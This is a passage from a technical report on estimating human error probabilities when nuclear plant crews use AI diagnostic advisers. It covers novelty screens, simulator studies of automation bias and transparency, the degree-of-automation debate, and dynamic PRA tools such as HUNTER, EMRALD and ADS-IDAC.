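Among the accepted predictions, 4.4 percent were wrong in the familiar range and 5.5 percent in the unseen one, but the share of correct predictions that the screen rejected rose from 6.3 to 35.5 percent. The network was deliberately made inaccurate to give the screen errors to catch, so its own error rate is not typical. The screen had to compare only three quantities, and Chen and colleagues had yet to test it on the ten or more that many training sets contain.

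A more recent screen caught every failed forecast but required more computation. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a fast substitute for MAAP, a physics code that simulates severe accidents. They counted a 72-hour forecast as a failure if it was worse than predicting each variable's average over the accident, and about 3.8 percent of forecasts failed. Their screen measured how far the forecast states lay from the training data and sent the more distant scenarios to MAAP for a full calculation.

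The screen accepted about 37 percent of 550 scenarios, and none of the accepted forecasts failed. But it rejected roughly 60 percent of the forecasts that would have been acceptable. With no failures in about 202 accepted scenarios, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5 percent. Jeong and colleagues call such a limit nominal because they chose the acceptance level on the same scenarios. They also warn that a forecast can stay close to the training data and still be badly wrong.

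All these scenarios came from one type of accident at one plant design. The model also received the actual times at which safety systems and operators acted, which a crew would not yet know during an accident. When the researchers held that information at its starting values in an earlier version of the model, the typical forecast error rose far above the failure threshold.

### Physics checks and operating envelopes

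A conservation law provides a simpler cross-check than sending doubtful cases to a physics code. If more water flows into a tank than out, the level should rise, and a diagnosis that implies otherwise is suspect. *Explainable discrepancy checker and diagnosis for digital Twin-based supervisory control system* concerns checks of this general kind for a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the equipment it represents. A physics check adds most when it uses a measurement the tool lacks. For the leak in the NRC study, a heat balance across the exchanger might have worked, but only with temperatures and flows that were not among the seven inputs.

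An operating envelope is a stated range of conditions outside which the tool stops giving advice. The NRC's detector learned from data at about 99 percent power, so an envelope could switch it off when the plant ran at reduced power. Wang, Lin and Dinh developed a method for reactor digital twins that classifies inputs as covered or not covered by the training data. An envelope makes the analyst's work easier because the tool gives no advice in a sequence that clearly takes the plant outside it. But an envelope would not have switched the tool off for the leaking tube, since every reading that the tool used still looked normal.

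### The detector as a further branch

A novelty detector adds a third outcome to the split between right and wrong advice:

HEP = P(right advice passed) × HEP(right advice) + P(wrong advice passed) × HEP(wrong advice) + P(advice withheld) × HEP(no advice).

In the earlier worked example, these human error probabilities were 0.005 with right advice, 0.505 with wrong advice and 0.01 with no advice. The next table combines them with the results of Chen and colleagues as an illustration only, because their network predicted a temperature and did not advise a crew.

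| Transients | Right advice passed | Wrong advice passed | Advice withheld | HEP without the screen | HEP with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range as training | 71.0% | 3.3% | 25.8% | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| More severe, unseen | 47.2% | 2.8% | 50.0% | 0.139 | 0.021 |

The screen removes most of the harm, but the crew's HEP would still be lower without the tool, at 0.01. With these numbers, the tool lowers the HEP only if less than 1 percent of the advice that reaches the crew is wrong. How often the screen withholds advice doesn't change that threshold, provided that the crew then performs as well as it did before the plant had the tool.

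A crew that has come to rely on the tool may perform worse without it than a crew that never had it. If the reliant crew's HEP without advice is 0.02, the figure used earlier, even a perfect screen that blocked every wrong prediction would leave an overall HEP of about 0.013 in the unseen transients, compared with 0.01 for a crew that never had the tool.

The analyst also needs to know what the crew sees when the tool withholds its main recommendation. The Korean prototype described in *Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) shows a confidence level beside each suggested procedure. If no procedure fits, operators can turn to another display, which suggests the faulty system and actions to recover it. Learned models produce those suggestions too, so an accident unlike the training data could make both displays unreliable.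 The analyst should therefore not treat the second display as an independent backup in the risk model.

### Estimating the detector's miss rate

When an accident is missing from a classifier's categories, the classifier can't name it correctly. The detector either withholds the advice or passes a wrong diagnosis, and its miss rate m determines the result:

HEP = (1 − m) × 0.01 + m × 0.505.

For the steam line break that Kim, Chae and Koo left out of training, this gives an HEP of 0.015 for the best version of the classifier, 0.063 for the middle one and 0.32 for the worst. The choice of activation function, which few risk analysts would think to ask about, changes the HEP by a factor of more than 20.

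If the analyst can accept only a 10 percent rise in the HEP, from 0.010 to 0.011, the miss rate must be below about 0.2 percent. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes about 1,500 unfamiliar accidents without a miss. Repeated simulations of one accident do not count as separate tests here, because the detector has to recognize types of accident it was not trained on. Kim, Chae and Koo tested three such types. Even if one version of their classifier had caught all three, the upper limit on the share of other types it might miss would still have been 63 percent.

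Longer lists of events help only to a limited extent. Choi and colleagues mention about one hundred procedures for abnormal situations at one Korean reactor design. If each procedure covered a different type of event, and a developer left the types out one at a time without a single miss, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3 percent. This limit also assumes that unknown accidents resemble a random draw from the list, which is doubtful because they are by definition accidents that nobody listed.

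An analyst can still check whether the miss rate matters by setting m to 1 for every sequence outside the tested types and rerunning the PRA. If the core damage frequency barely changes, a rough estimate of m is good enough. If it rises sharply, further tests on familiar accidents won't resolve the uncertainty in m, and the plant needs a safeguard that works even when the detector misses the accident.

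## Measuring how crews respond to automation and advice in simulators

When a novelty detector fails to flag a wrong diagnosis, the crew is the next barrier. Accidents are too rare to show how often crews catch such mistakes, so researchers study the question mostly in control-room simulators. They usually aim to compare designs rather than estimate probabilities, so an analyst who wants to derive a probability from their work has to check what they recorded.

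### What an experiment has to record

To fill in the tree of right and wrong advice, an experimenter has to record whether each recommendation was right, whether the crew followed it, how long they took, and what they would have done without it, which is the hardest of these to find out.

Researchers outside nuclear power often ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, and again afterward. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested advice from several AI systems at once, scores how often participants kept their own correct answer when the AI's was wrong. This is the parameter q from the 2008 tree. Its counterpart, r, is how often people give up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. Asking first may change the result, because a crew that has announced a diagnosis may resist contrary advice more than one that is still undecided.

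Comparing separate groups avoids the question. If unaided crews are right with probability b_c, crews who receive only wrong advice should succeed with probability b_c × q, and crews who receive only right advice with probability b_c + (1 − b_c) × r. Rearranging gives

q = P(correct | wrong advice) / b_c,

r = [P(correct | right advice) − b_c] / (1 − b_c).

This assumes that wrong advice never leads a mistaken crew to the right answer, and that people examine the evidence as carefully with the tool as without it.

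A medical example shows the calculation. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews research on automation bias, the habit of relying on automated output instead of checking. In one experiment, resident doctors read 57 percent of heart traces correctly without software, but only 48 percent with software that the researchers had made inaccurate. If all of the software's readings were wrong, q was 0.48 / 0.57, or about 0.84, so the residents lost roughly one correct answer in six.

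Other published rates are harder to use. Stein reports that clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after automated guidance in 6 to 11 percent of cases, which isn't the same as 1 − q. If those percentages count all consultations, and clinicians who were right received wrong advice in a quarter of them, the clinicians would have followed 24 to 44 percent of that wrong advice.

Estimating r takes even more participants, since a crew can only be rescued if it starts out wrong. On a task with an HEP of 0.1, an experimenter who tests 20 crews can expect about two to err. Harder tasks produce more errors, but the resulting r may not apply to easy tasks.

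Response times contain more information than a count of crews who finished in time, but the rare slow crews still matter most. Suppose crews take 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and must respond within 20. Then 2.3 percent of crews would be too slow if the times follow a normal distribution, compared with 4.1 percent if they follow a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of slow responses. A sample of twenty crews would rarely show which distribution is right.

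Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing what crews do in a simulator. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a language-model chat interface with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks, and measures participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions. Stein describes pilots who said a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but who then shut one down in the simulator because of such an alert.

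### Letting operators see what the automation is doing

Operators might catch more of the automation's mistakes if they could see what it was doing. Human factors researchers call this transparency, but engineers in other fields use the word for nearly the opposite. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the first kind "seeing-into" transparency, in which the display shows the automation's goals, activities, inner workings and effects. They call the second kind "seeing-through" transparency, in which the technology stays out of sight and the user seems to deal directly with the task.

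For an automatic controller that keeps a tank's water at a set level, a seeing-into display might show which sensor the controller is reading, its target level and how far it has opened the valve. A seeing-through display would show only the tank. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between Boeing's developers and the regulator as evidence that hiding the 737 MAX's flight-control function from pilots was a deliberate seeing-through design choice.

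Seeing-into transparency covers both how the automation reaches a decision and what it is doing to the plant. A neural network's inner workings would mean little to an operator, but a display can still show which valve the network has moved and how the water level responded. Bye uses "seeing-through" more loosely, for explaining what a system is for, and thinks designers might be able to show the reasons behind an AI's conclusions even if its inner workings remain a black box.

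The best nuclear evidence comes from the Halden project. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. In two of them, crews performed better with displays that made component-level automation visible, such as the controllers that regulate temperature and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, automation carried out procedures and displays showed what it was doing, but the displays did not improve performance.

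An AI adviser is more like the procedure automation than like an interlock. One symbol can show whether an interlock is blocking an action, but software that works through a procedure has a plan, a current step and an interpretation of the plant's state that may be wrong. Skraaning and Jamieson urge caution about extending the principle to such agents.

Research in other fields supports that caution. The most ambitious transparency model, developed at a US military laboratory, predicts that more transparency will improve task performance. Skraaning and colleagues found that it did so only sometimes, and that its measured effects on operators' awareness were small or absent. In a large study of clinicians that Stein reviews, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations added, the drop was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant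 improvement. An analyst therefore has little basis for raising q on the grounds that a tool provides explanations.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Operators may struggle to take over from automation that has been doing most of their job. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a version of this idea called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation (DOA) is how much of a task the machine takes over. Their group's 2014 analysis of 18 studies found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but performance suffered more when the automation failed. Operators also had less situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what the system is doing.

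Most of the evidence came from students in laboratories. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies included anyone else, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then looked for the effect in data from professional operators, using an experiment that Halden researchers had run in 2002.

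Crews in that experiment tested a reactor's pressure relief system using a computerized procedure system set to one of four degrees of automation, the lowest fully manual. During the tests, a valve failed to close. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) presented the results in the slides of a talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Partial eta-squared measures effect size as the share of variation that the degree of automation accounts for, excluding variation from the other factors in the design.

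| Measure | Effect of more automation | Partial eta-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | None established | – |
| Task performance | None established | – |
| Workload | None established | – |
| Situation awareness | Improved | 0.30 |
| Operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | 0.20 |

The improvement in awareness is weaker than the 0.30 suggests, because that figure describes a straight-line trend across the four degrees of automation. The overall test gave F(3, 63) = 2.68, with a borderline p-value of 0.05. This F value corresponds to a partial eta-squared of (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63), or about 0.11.

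Three other experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning describe in the same talk, also gave the theory little support.

- Another 2002 experiment used a simulator at the French utility EDF to compare degrees of procedure automation. Routine work became more efficient, F(2, 10) = 6.80, with no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. One slide says that the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, while another calls them licensed operators.
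- For a 1998 study, experts had rated six realistic scenarios by level of automation. When the researchers tried to confirm the ratings by counting and timing what the automatic devices did, they could justify almost any rating.
- In 2009, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the data for operators who had lost touch with the plant and found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators had kept up. After experts had examined the 17, the team concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

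Wickens and colleagues reply that the 2002 Halden experiment did not test their claim, because the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A more capable aid that works might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They add that the awareness measure was based on how important operators said each reading was, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the failure, and it included only eight crews. With so few crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between crews.

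Low statistical power also weakens the wider comparison. Jamieson and Skraaning tabulated their own results with those of the four studies that had not used students, and most of the entries were zero. They used the 2014 analysis's method, which ranks two conditions differently only if the difference between them is statistically significant. A zero can therefore mean that automation had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

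Part of the dispute is about what counts as an automation failure. Wickens and colleagues count only cases in which the aid stops working or gives wrong output. A taxonomy presented in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) also includes cases in which a component breaks and the automation continues its usual control actions without detecting the fault. Both kinds of failure can harm a plant, but they belong on different branches of a risk model. The 2002 Halden experiment informs the HEP for a crew whose aid is working. The laboratory studies are more relevant to the HEP for a crew whose aid has failed, but most of their participants had no professional skill to draw on. Neither set of results gives an error rate for licensed crews who receive wrong advice, so an analyst shouldn't use the Halden result to assume that crews will recover from it.

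Newer experiments at Halden address this gap. Skraaning describes a compact simulator of a small modular reactor in which researchers study automation that works against other automation or hides a fault from the operator. They test operators one at a time, so the results won't reflect help from colleagues. That may matter less than it seems, because Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag.

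Other studies of computerized procedures use the measures that are easiest to collect. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues compared how emergency procedures at three levels of automation affected mental workload and situation awareness. Neither measure is an error rate, though both may influence how often operators err.

### Experiments with AI advisers

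A search of work published up to December 2026 found no measured error rates for nuclear operators using a language-model adviser, so Nuclear AI Wiki's April statement that none existed still holds. By then, researchers had produced displays, evaluation frameworks and plans for experiments.

In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory (INL) to identify what drives operators' trust in language models. They had begun experiments on color-coding a model's answers by confidence, and planned to compare university students with laboratory staff. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), also at INL, evaluated accuracy and user trust for several versions of a small language model that searches and summarizes NRC documents. The model is a research aid and does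 not advise a crew during an accident.

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a control-room display closer to what an analyst would want to test. It shows the most likely abnormal condition, and operators can open further panels to see the other candidates, the evidence for each and whether any sensors look faulty. The paper covers only the design. If the researchers later test it with crews, they could log which panels the operators open to find out whether crews check the diagnosis before acting on it.

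At least one relevant experiment has simulated a process plant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant and 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups of 23. The groups had different levels of support, and only the group with the most support had an AI system to help with decisions. Comparing groups this way can show whether AI support helps on average, but it can't separate q from r unless the experimenters also control when the advice is wrong.

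INL researchers have proposed a way to separate trust from judgment. *Application of signal detection theory in evaluating trust* (2025) borrows a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Applied to advice, accepting a correct recommendation is a hit and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. The measure of judgment is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

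where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. Imagine one operator who accepts 95 percent of correct advice and 50 percent of wrong advice, and another who accepts 50 percent and 5 percent. Both have a d′ of about 1.6, so they tell good advice from bad equally well, but the first is far more trusting.

The difference in trust can matter a great deal for a PRA, but a study that reported only d′ would not show it, because the two operators have the same d′. If these rates apply when the operator and the tool disagree, they give r and 1 − q directly. If the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and the unaided HEP is 0.01, the trusting operator's HEP rises to about 0.026 and the cautious operator's falls to about 0.008.

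### What 20 crews can show

Suppose researchers give 20 licensed crews a wrong diagnosis and 4 of them follow it. The best estimate of the probability of following wrong advice, 1 − q, is 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 percent. The table shows the range of HEPs this interval implies, assuming the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, the unaided HEP is 0.010 and r = 0.5.

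| Crews that follow wrong advice | 95% interval for 1 − q | Resulting HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% | 0.008 to 0.027 |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% | 0.012 to 0.020 |
| 80 of 400 | 16% to 24% | 0.013 to 0.017 |

With 20 crews, an analyst can't tell whether the tool slightly reduces the HEP or nearly triples it, but with 100 it is reasonably clear that the tool does harm. If the tool is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the 20-crew interval for the HEP is 0.006 to 0.009, so even a study this small would support the conclusion that the tool helps. The number of crews needed therefore depends on the tool's reliability, which developers can estimate with cheaper tests that involve no operators.

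Comparing two displays takes more crews than testing one. Researchers would need about 62 crews per display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new display cuts the share of misled crews from 30 to 10 percent. With groups of 23, as in the formaldehyde experiment, they would miss that difference more than half the time.

Researchers often have each crew run several scenarios, which helps less than the number of runs suggests. A crew that trusts the tool in one scenario will probably trust it in the next. If each crew makes m runs and the correlation between its runs is ρ, the runs are worth only as much as

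(number of runs) / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Eight crews with four scenarios each make 32 runs, but with a correlation of 0.3 these count as about 17.

Licensed operators are scarce, so researchers also test other people. The NRC ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks at its Human Performance Test Facility while working out how to use novices, and the facility also tests formerly licensed operators. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* pictures one of the facility's tools, a simplified desktop simulator called Rancor Microworld. Novices make larger samples possible, but their q may differ from a licensed operator's. According to Stein, experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices, though not immune. A novice's rate of following wrong advice might therefore serve as a cautious value for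 a licensed crew, if the novice knows enough to form a diagnosis.

Experiments on AI advice in other fields make similar compromises. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that many studies recruit lay people or online workers, and that about a third of those reviewed used an imitation AI instead of a real one. An imitation lets the experimenter control exactly when the advice is wrong. But it makes only the errors the experimenter thought of, and a real model's errors may be more or less convincing.

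### Failures that crews expect

Simulator studies of how crews respond to bad advice need to include far more of it than a usable tool would give. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, set the accuracy of a simulated AI at 75 percent so that there would be enough errors to measure over-reliance without making participants distrust the system. If a plant's tool is right 99 percent of the time, its operators have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no errors in their first 50 uses.

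People who see an aid fail one time in four have good reason to check it, but those who have never seen it fail tend to stop checking, which researchers call learned carelessness. Crews in a simulator also know that something will probably go wrong during the session, whereas an operator in the plant might wait years for a serious disturbance. Experiments with frequent staged errors are therefore likely to overestimate q, because the crews are on guard. They may also underestimate r, because crews who have learned to doubt the tool will reject some of its correct advice.

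Only the first staged error catches a crew unprepared, so a more realistic experiment would give each crew a long run of good advice and then a single wrong recommendation. With one observation per crew, 20 crews would give the wide interval calculated above.

Real tools can also become less reliable without warning, for instance after a sensor drifts. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* uses data from 60 people to estimate how large a hidden loss of reliability has to be before half of them report it. The participants saw up to 100 trials, with losses of 0, 5 or 10 percent. Even a careful observer would find such losses hard to detect, because an aid that is right 90 percent of the time makes about 10 errors in 100 uses, give or take 3, and a loss of 5 percentage points adds only 5 more. An operator who consulted such an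 aid once a week would take almost two years to reach 100 uses.

Plants could try to make their crews as watchful as the ones in experiments. Stein reports that pilots become less prone to automation bias if their training includes deliberate automation failures, and that warning them about failures is less effective. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, an adviser that mixes good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This would probably raise q, but crews would also reject more correct advice and spend more time checking, perhaps during an accident that leaves little time for it. Training sessions avoid these problems, but their effect may fade. If q was measured soon after such training, an analyst would need a second measurement, made months later, before using q for an accident that could happen at any time.

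## Simulating crews, automation and plant together over time

During an accident, an advisory tool may revise its diagnosis while the operators are working through a procedure and the plant is losing water, so the crew may have to judge more than one recommendation. Dynamic PRA simulates the plant, its equipment and the crew through time instead of fixing the order of events beforehand. It can therefore represent advice that comes late or changes, which the static tree of right and wrong advice can't.

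### What a fixed event tree leaves out

A conventional event tree might have one branch point for "crew isolates the damaged steam generator within 20 minutes". A crew that finishes in minute 5 and one that finishes in minute 19 both count as successes, although in the slower case the plant has lost more coolant and the crew has less time for its next task.

Acosta and Siu (1993), in *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, trace such problems to treating operator errors like hardware failures. The tree omits many of the conditions that make an error likely, such as the crew's earlier decisions. Analysts therefore find it hard to justify more than a negligible probability that operators will turn off a safety system they need, as operators did at Three Mile Island. The tree also doesn't distinguish between different ways of getting an action wrong, which may leave the plant in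 different states. Analysts simulate the physics and study the timing of tasks, but they do so separately and use the results to inform their judgment.

Advice makes these gaps larger. The static tree counts a correct diagnosis as right advice even if it comes too late to use. If the tool first diagnoses a loss of coolant and changes this to a ruptured tube six minutes later, the crew may already be several steps into the wrong procedure. An operator who is reading the tool's output and comparing it with the gauges also has less time to watch the water level.

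### One simulated accident, step by step

Suppose an analyst adds a diagnostic tool to a simulation of a ruptured steam generator tube. The simulation advances in 30-second steps, as Acosta and Siu's did.

1. A physics model calculates the state of the plant. Three minutes after the rupture, reactor pressure is falling, but the radiation alarm has not yet sounded.
2. A model of the tool turns these readings into advice. A small loss of coolant has similar early symptoms, so the tool names that accident.
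3. A model of the crew determines what the operators do. They have, say, a 70 percent chance of accepting the diagnosis and opening the procedure for a loss of coolant.
4. The physics model advances by 30 seconds, allowing for the crew's actions. The radiation alarm sounds, and the tool now names a ruptured tube.
5. The program deals with chance by branching or by random sampling. A branching program follows both the crews that accepted the first diagnosis and those that rejected it, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A sampling program draws a random number, follows one of the two paths, and later repeats the whole accident with new numbers.
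6. Each path ends in a safe state or a failure, such as an overfilled steam generator. The failure probability is the total weight of the failed branches or the share of sampled runs that failed.

Boring, Lew and colleagues (2024), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER 3.0) User Guide*, write the loop between crew and plant as two equations:

h(t+1) = h(h(t); s(t)),

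s(t+1) = s(s(t); h(t)).

Here h stands for the crew's actions and s for the state of the plant. Neither can be calculated in advance without the other. To model an advisory tool, the analyst would add its advice, a(t), which depends on s(t) and is an input to the crew's next action.

Branching soon produces too many paths. In Acosta and Siu's model, the plant and crew could move to any of about 96 million states at each step. Acosta and Siu reduced the problem to roughly 200 scenarios in total by limiting what could fail, discarding unlikely paths and merging paths on which the crew and equipment were in the same state and the pressures and temperatures nearly matched. Before merging two paths in a model with an advisory tool, the analyst would also have to compare the advice each crew had received. Otherwise the program might combine a crew that had just seen the tool make a mistake with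 one that still trusted it.

Sampling avoids having to follow a rapidly growing number of paths, but it needs many runs to find rare failures. If the true failure probability is 0.001, 500 runs have a 61 percent chance of showing no failures, and estimating the probability to within about 10 percent takes 100,000 runs.

### From Cognitive Environment Simulation to ADS-IDAC

The Cognitive Environment Simulation, which the NRC sponsored in the 1980s, used AI to imitate an operator rather than advise one. Woods, Pople and Roth explain in *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance* that the program read data from a plant simulator, formed explanations for unexpected readings and decided what to do. A person then entered its decisions at the controls. In 1990 they reported running it on a textbook tube rupture and on a harder case that added a loss of outside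 power and a broken seal. They ran the harder case twice, first giving the program refined knowledge and then naive knowledge, and its behavior changed in plausible ways. Such comparisons help an analyst look for possible errors but don't give their probabilities.

Acosta and Siu used a simpler crew model that tracked what the crew believed was happening and which procedure step it planned to take. They assigned most of the crew's probabilities by judgment, on a scale that started at 0 for "certain no", went next to 0.01 for "very very unlikely", and ended at 1. So no judged event could have a probability between 0 and 0.01, where many HEPs in an ordinary PRA fall.

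They also tested what happened when the crew lost its radiation monitor. The probability of cooling and depressurizing the reactor fell from 99 to 91 percent, or from 89 to 72 percent when emergency feedwater had also failed. The runs also differed in how readily the program discarded unlikely paths, so the comparison is approximate. Still, it suggests that losing a source of information can do more harm when equipment has also failed, and the same may be true of losing an AI tool.

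In Acosta and Siu's model, the most likely path to an overfilled steam generator began with a correct diagnosis. Relief valves then failed to open, and the crew followed a procedure that ended depressurization too early. A diagnostic tool would not have prevented this failure, though a tool that predicted how the plant would respond might have. The model included one computer aid, the safety parameter display, which they assumed always worked.

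ADS-IDAC, developed at the University of Maryland, combines a more detailed crew model with a detailed plant model. *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance* (Coyne, 2009) describes branches for crews that work quickly or slowly, skip steps, rely on memory instead of checking an instrument, or act on a mistaken belief. Coyne concluded that a fairly small number of such rules could reproduce much of the variation between real crews. A rule for crews that accept the tool's advice without checking it would fit easily into this scheme, although the analyst would still need the probability that a crew does so.

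### HUNTER and EMRALD

HUNTER, developed at INL, creates a virtual operator that follows a written procedure on a simulated plant. The current version runs on the simplified Rancor simulator. HUNTER breaks each procedure step into small tasks, such as checking an indicator or operating a control. Each task has a range of possible durations and an error probability, which stress, fatigue and experience can change. INL researchers measured the durations in experiments but took the basic error probabilities from the NRC's 1983 handbook.

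Because the virtual operator and the plant respond to each other, delays can build up. Boring and colleagues give the example of an operator who takes one to five minutes to respond. A slow response lets more alarms go off, which may raise the operator's stress and slow the next decision. An analyst who entered a preset response time into a plant model would miss this effect.

In a test of an earlier version, the virtual operator completed the response to a loss of feedwater in all 500 runs, taking 302 seconds on average. It completed a plant startup in 404 of 500 runs. The program recorded 10 failed actions and 20 failed checks during the startup runs. Those 30 errors could explain at most 30 of the 96 incomplete runs, so at least 66 had another cause. An analysis that only added up the probabilities of these errors would have missed most of the failures.

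Boring and colleagues repeated the startup with the current version, again with 500 runs per condition. In half the conditions, the virtual operator also watched the reactor temperature throughout and adjusted the plant when necessary.

| Virtual operator | Completed, procedure only | Completed, also watching temperature | Tripped, procedure only | Tripped, also watching temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
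| Normal experience, no time pressure | 69.0% | 77.8% | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Normal experience, time pressure | 81.2% | 89.2% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Low experience, no time pressure | 6.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| Low experience, time pressure | 47.8% | 51.0% | 14.8% | 11.2% |

The inexperienced operator's completion rate rises from 6 to 48 percent under time pressure, a counterintuitive result explained by where the runs failed. In many runs, the virtual operator was too slow to connect the turbine before the plant left the required conditions, and it is not able to go back and try again as a real operator would. Boring and colleagues say that the rates probably do not reflect actual performance and need calibration.

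EMRALD, also from INL, is a dynamic PRA program built mainly to model equipment failures. It can exchange information with SAPHIRE, a widely used program for event trees and fault trees. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2022), in *An Approach to Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, proposed a way to model operators' procedures in EMRALD itself. INL researchers later built a reduced version of HUNTER into the program, so a risk analyst can choose a ready-made procedure for a human failure event without building a crew model.

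HUNTER has modeled ordinary automation to some extent. In the startup runs, an automatic controller moves the reactor's control rods and works as designed, though under time pressure the virtual operator sometimes changes the power target before the controller has caught up. The HUNTER guide gives automated interfaces and other new technology as reasons for dynamic HRA, but it mentions no AI adviser in the analyses it lists, which cover a station blackout, a tube rupture, a loss of feedwater and startup. Its EMRALD example, also a loss of feedwater, has no AI adviser either.

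An AI adviser could be added without a new kind of program, because HUNTER already has a task type for receiving verbal or written instructions. The analyst could make the tool a source of instructions that are sometimes wrong. The virtual operator would then need rules for checking the advice, rejecting it and recovering from a mistake. Recovery matters most, because if the operator can't go back and retry, every piece of wrong advice it accepts would lead to a failure.

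### When time is the limit

A much simpler model can show how timing changes the value of advice. Suppose a crew has 20 minutes to start a cooling system, and response times follow a lognormal distribution. The probability of finishing too late is

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(T / m) / σ),

where T is the time available, m is the median response time, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the response time, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this invented example, σ is 0.4.

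| Advice | Median response time | Probability of finishing too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | 10% |
| Correct | 8 minutes | 1.1% |
| Wrong | 18 minutes | 40% |

If the tool is right 95 percent of the time, the probability of finishing too late is 0.95 × 0.011 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 3 percent, so the tool removes about 70 percent of the failures. In the static tree, with q and r at 0.5, a tool of the same quality raised the HEP from 1 to 3 percent.

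The failure probability with the tool is 3 percent in both models, but without it the crew fails ten times as often in the timing model as in the static tree. The timing model therefore has many slow crews for the tool to help, whereas in the static tree 99 percent of operators already have the right diagnosis and can only do worse by changing it. Wrong advice in the timing model delays the crew by some minutes, and 60 percent of the misled crews still finish in time. In the static tree, it permanently changes half of the correct diagnoses to wrong ones. As a result, the tool lowers the failure probability in the timing model if it is wrong less than 23 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in the static tree.

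Because a real crew can fail either way, the next table combines the two models with the IDHEAS-ECA formula, first for right advice and then for wrong advice, and weights the results by how often each kind of advice occurs.

| Time available | Too late, no tool | Too late, with tool | Either failure, no tool | Either failure, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 29% | 8.9% | 30% | 10% |
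| 20 minutes | 10% | 3.0% | 11% | 5.0% |
| 30 minutes | 1.1% | 0.55% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 60 minutes | 0.003% | 0.007% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

With these numbers, the tool lowers the total failure probability if the crew has less than about 26 minutes and raises it if the crew has more.

The benefit also depends on when the advice appears. If the crew waits five minutes for it before beginning the response modeled in the example, the probability of finishing too late rises from 3 to 8.9 percent. With a six-minute wait, the probability is 11 percent, slightly worse than having no tool. A developer who reports only the tool's accuracy leaves out the time it takes to give advice, which matters as much.

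### Language models as assistants and as simulated crews

By 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University had built two systems that apply language models to this work. *NuHF-Claw* is an assistant that estimates the operator's human error probability while the operator works and uses the estimate to limit what the AI may do. *TEAM-SimHRA* uses language models to simulate the crew.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of programs. A neural network identifies the disturbance from plant data, and another program turns the written procedure into a sequence of screen locations to click. A language model then writes code for ACT-R, an established computer model of human thinking, which predicts how long the operator will need. A separate language-model system uses IDHEAS-ECA to estimate the probability of a mental error. A Bayesian network combines the results. If the risk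 is low, an assistant may help with minor tasks such as finding the right screen. If the risk is high, it can only make suggestions that need the operator's approval.

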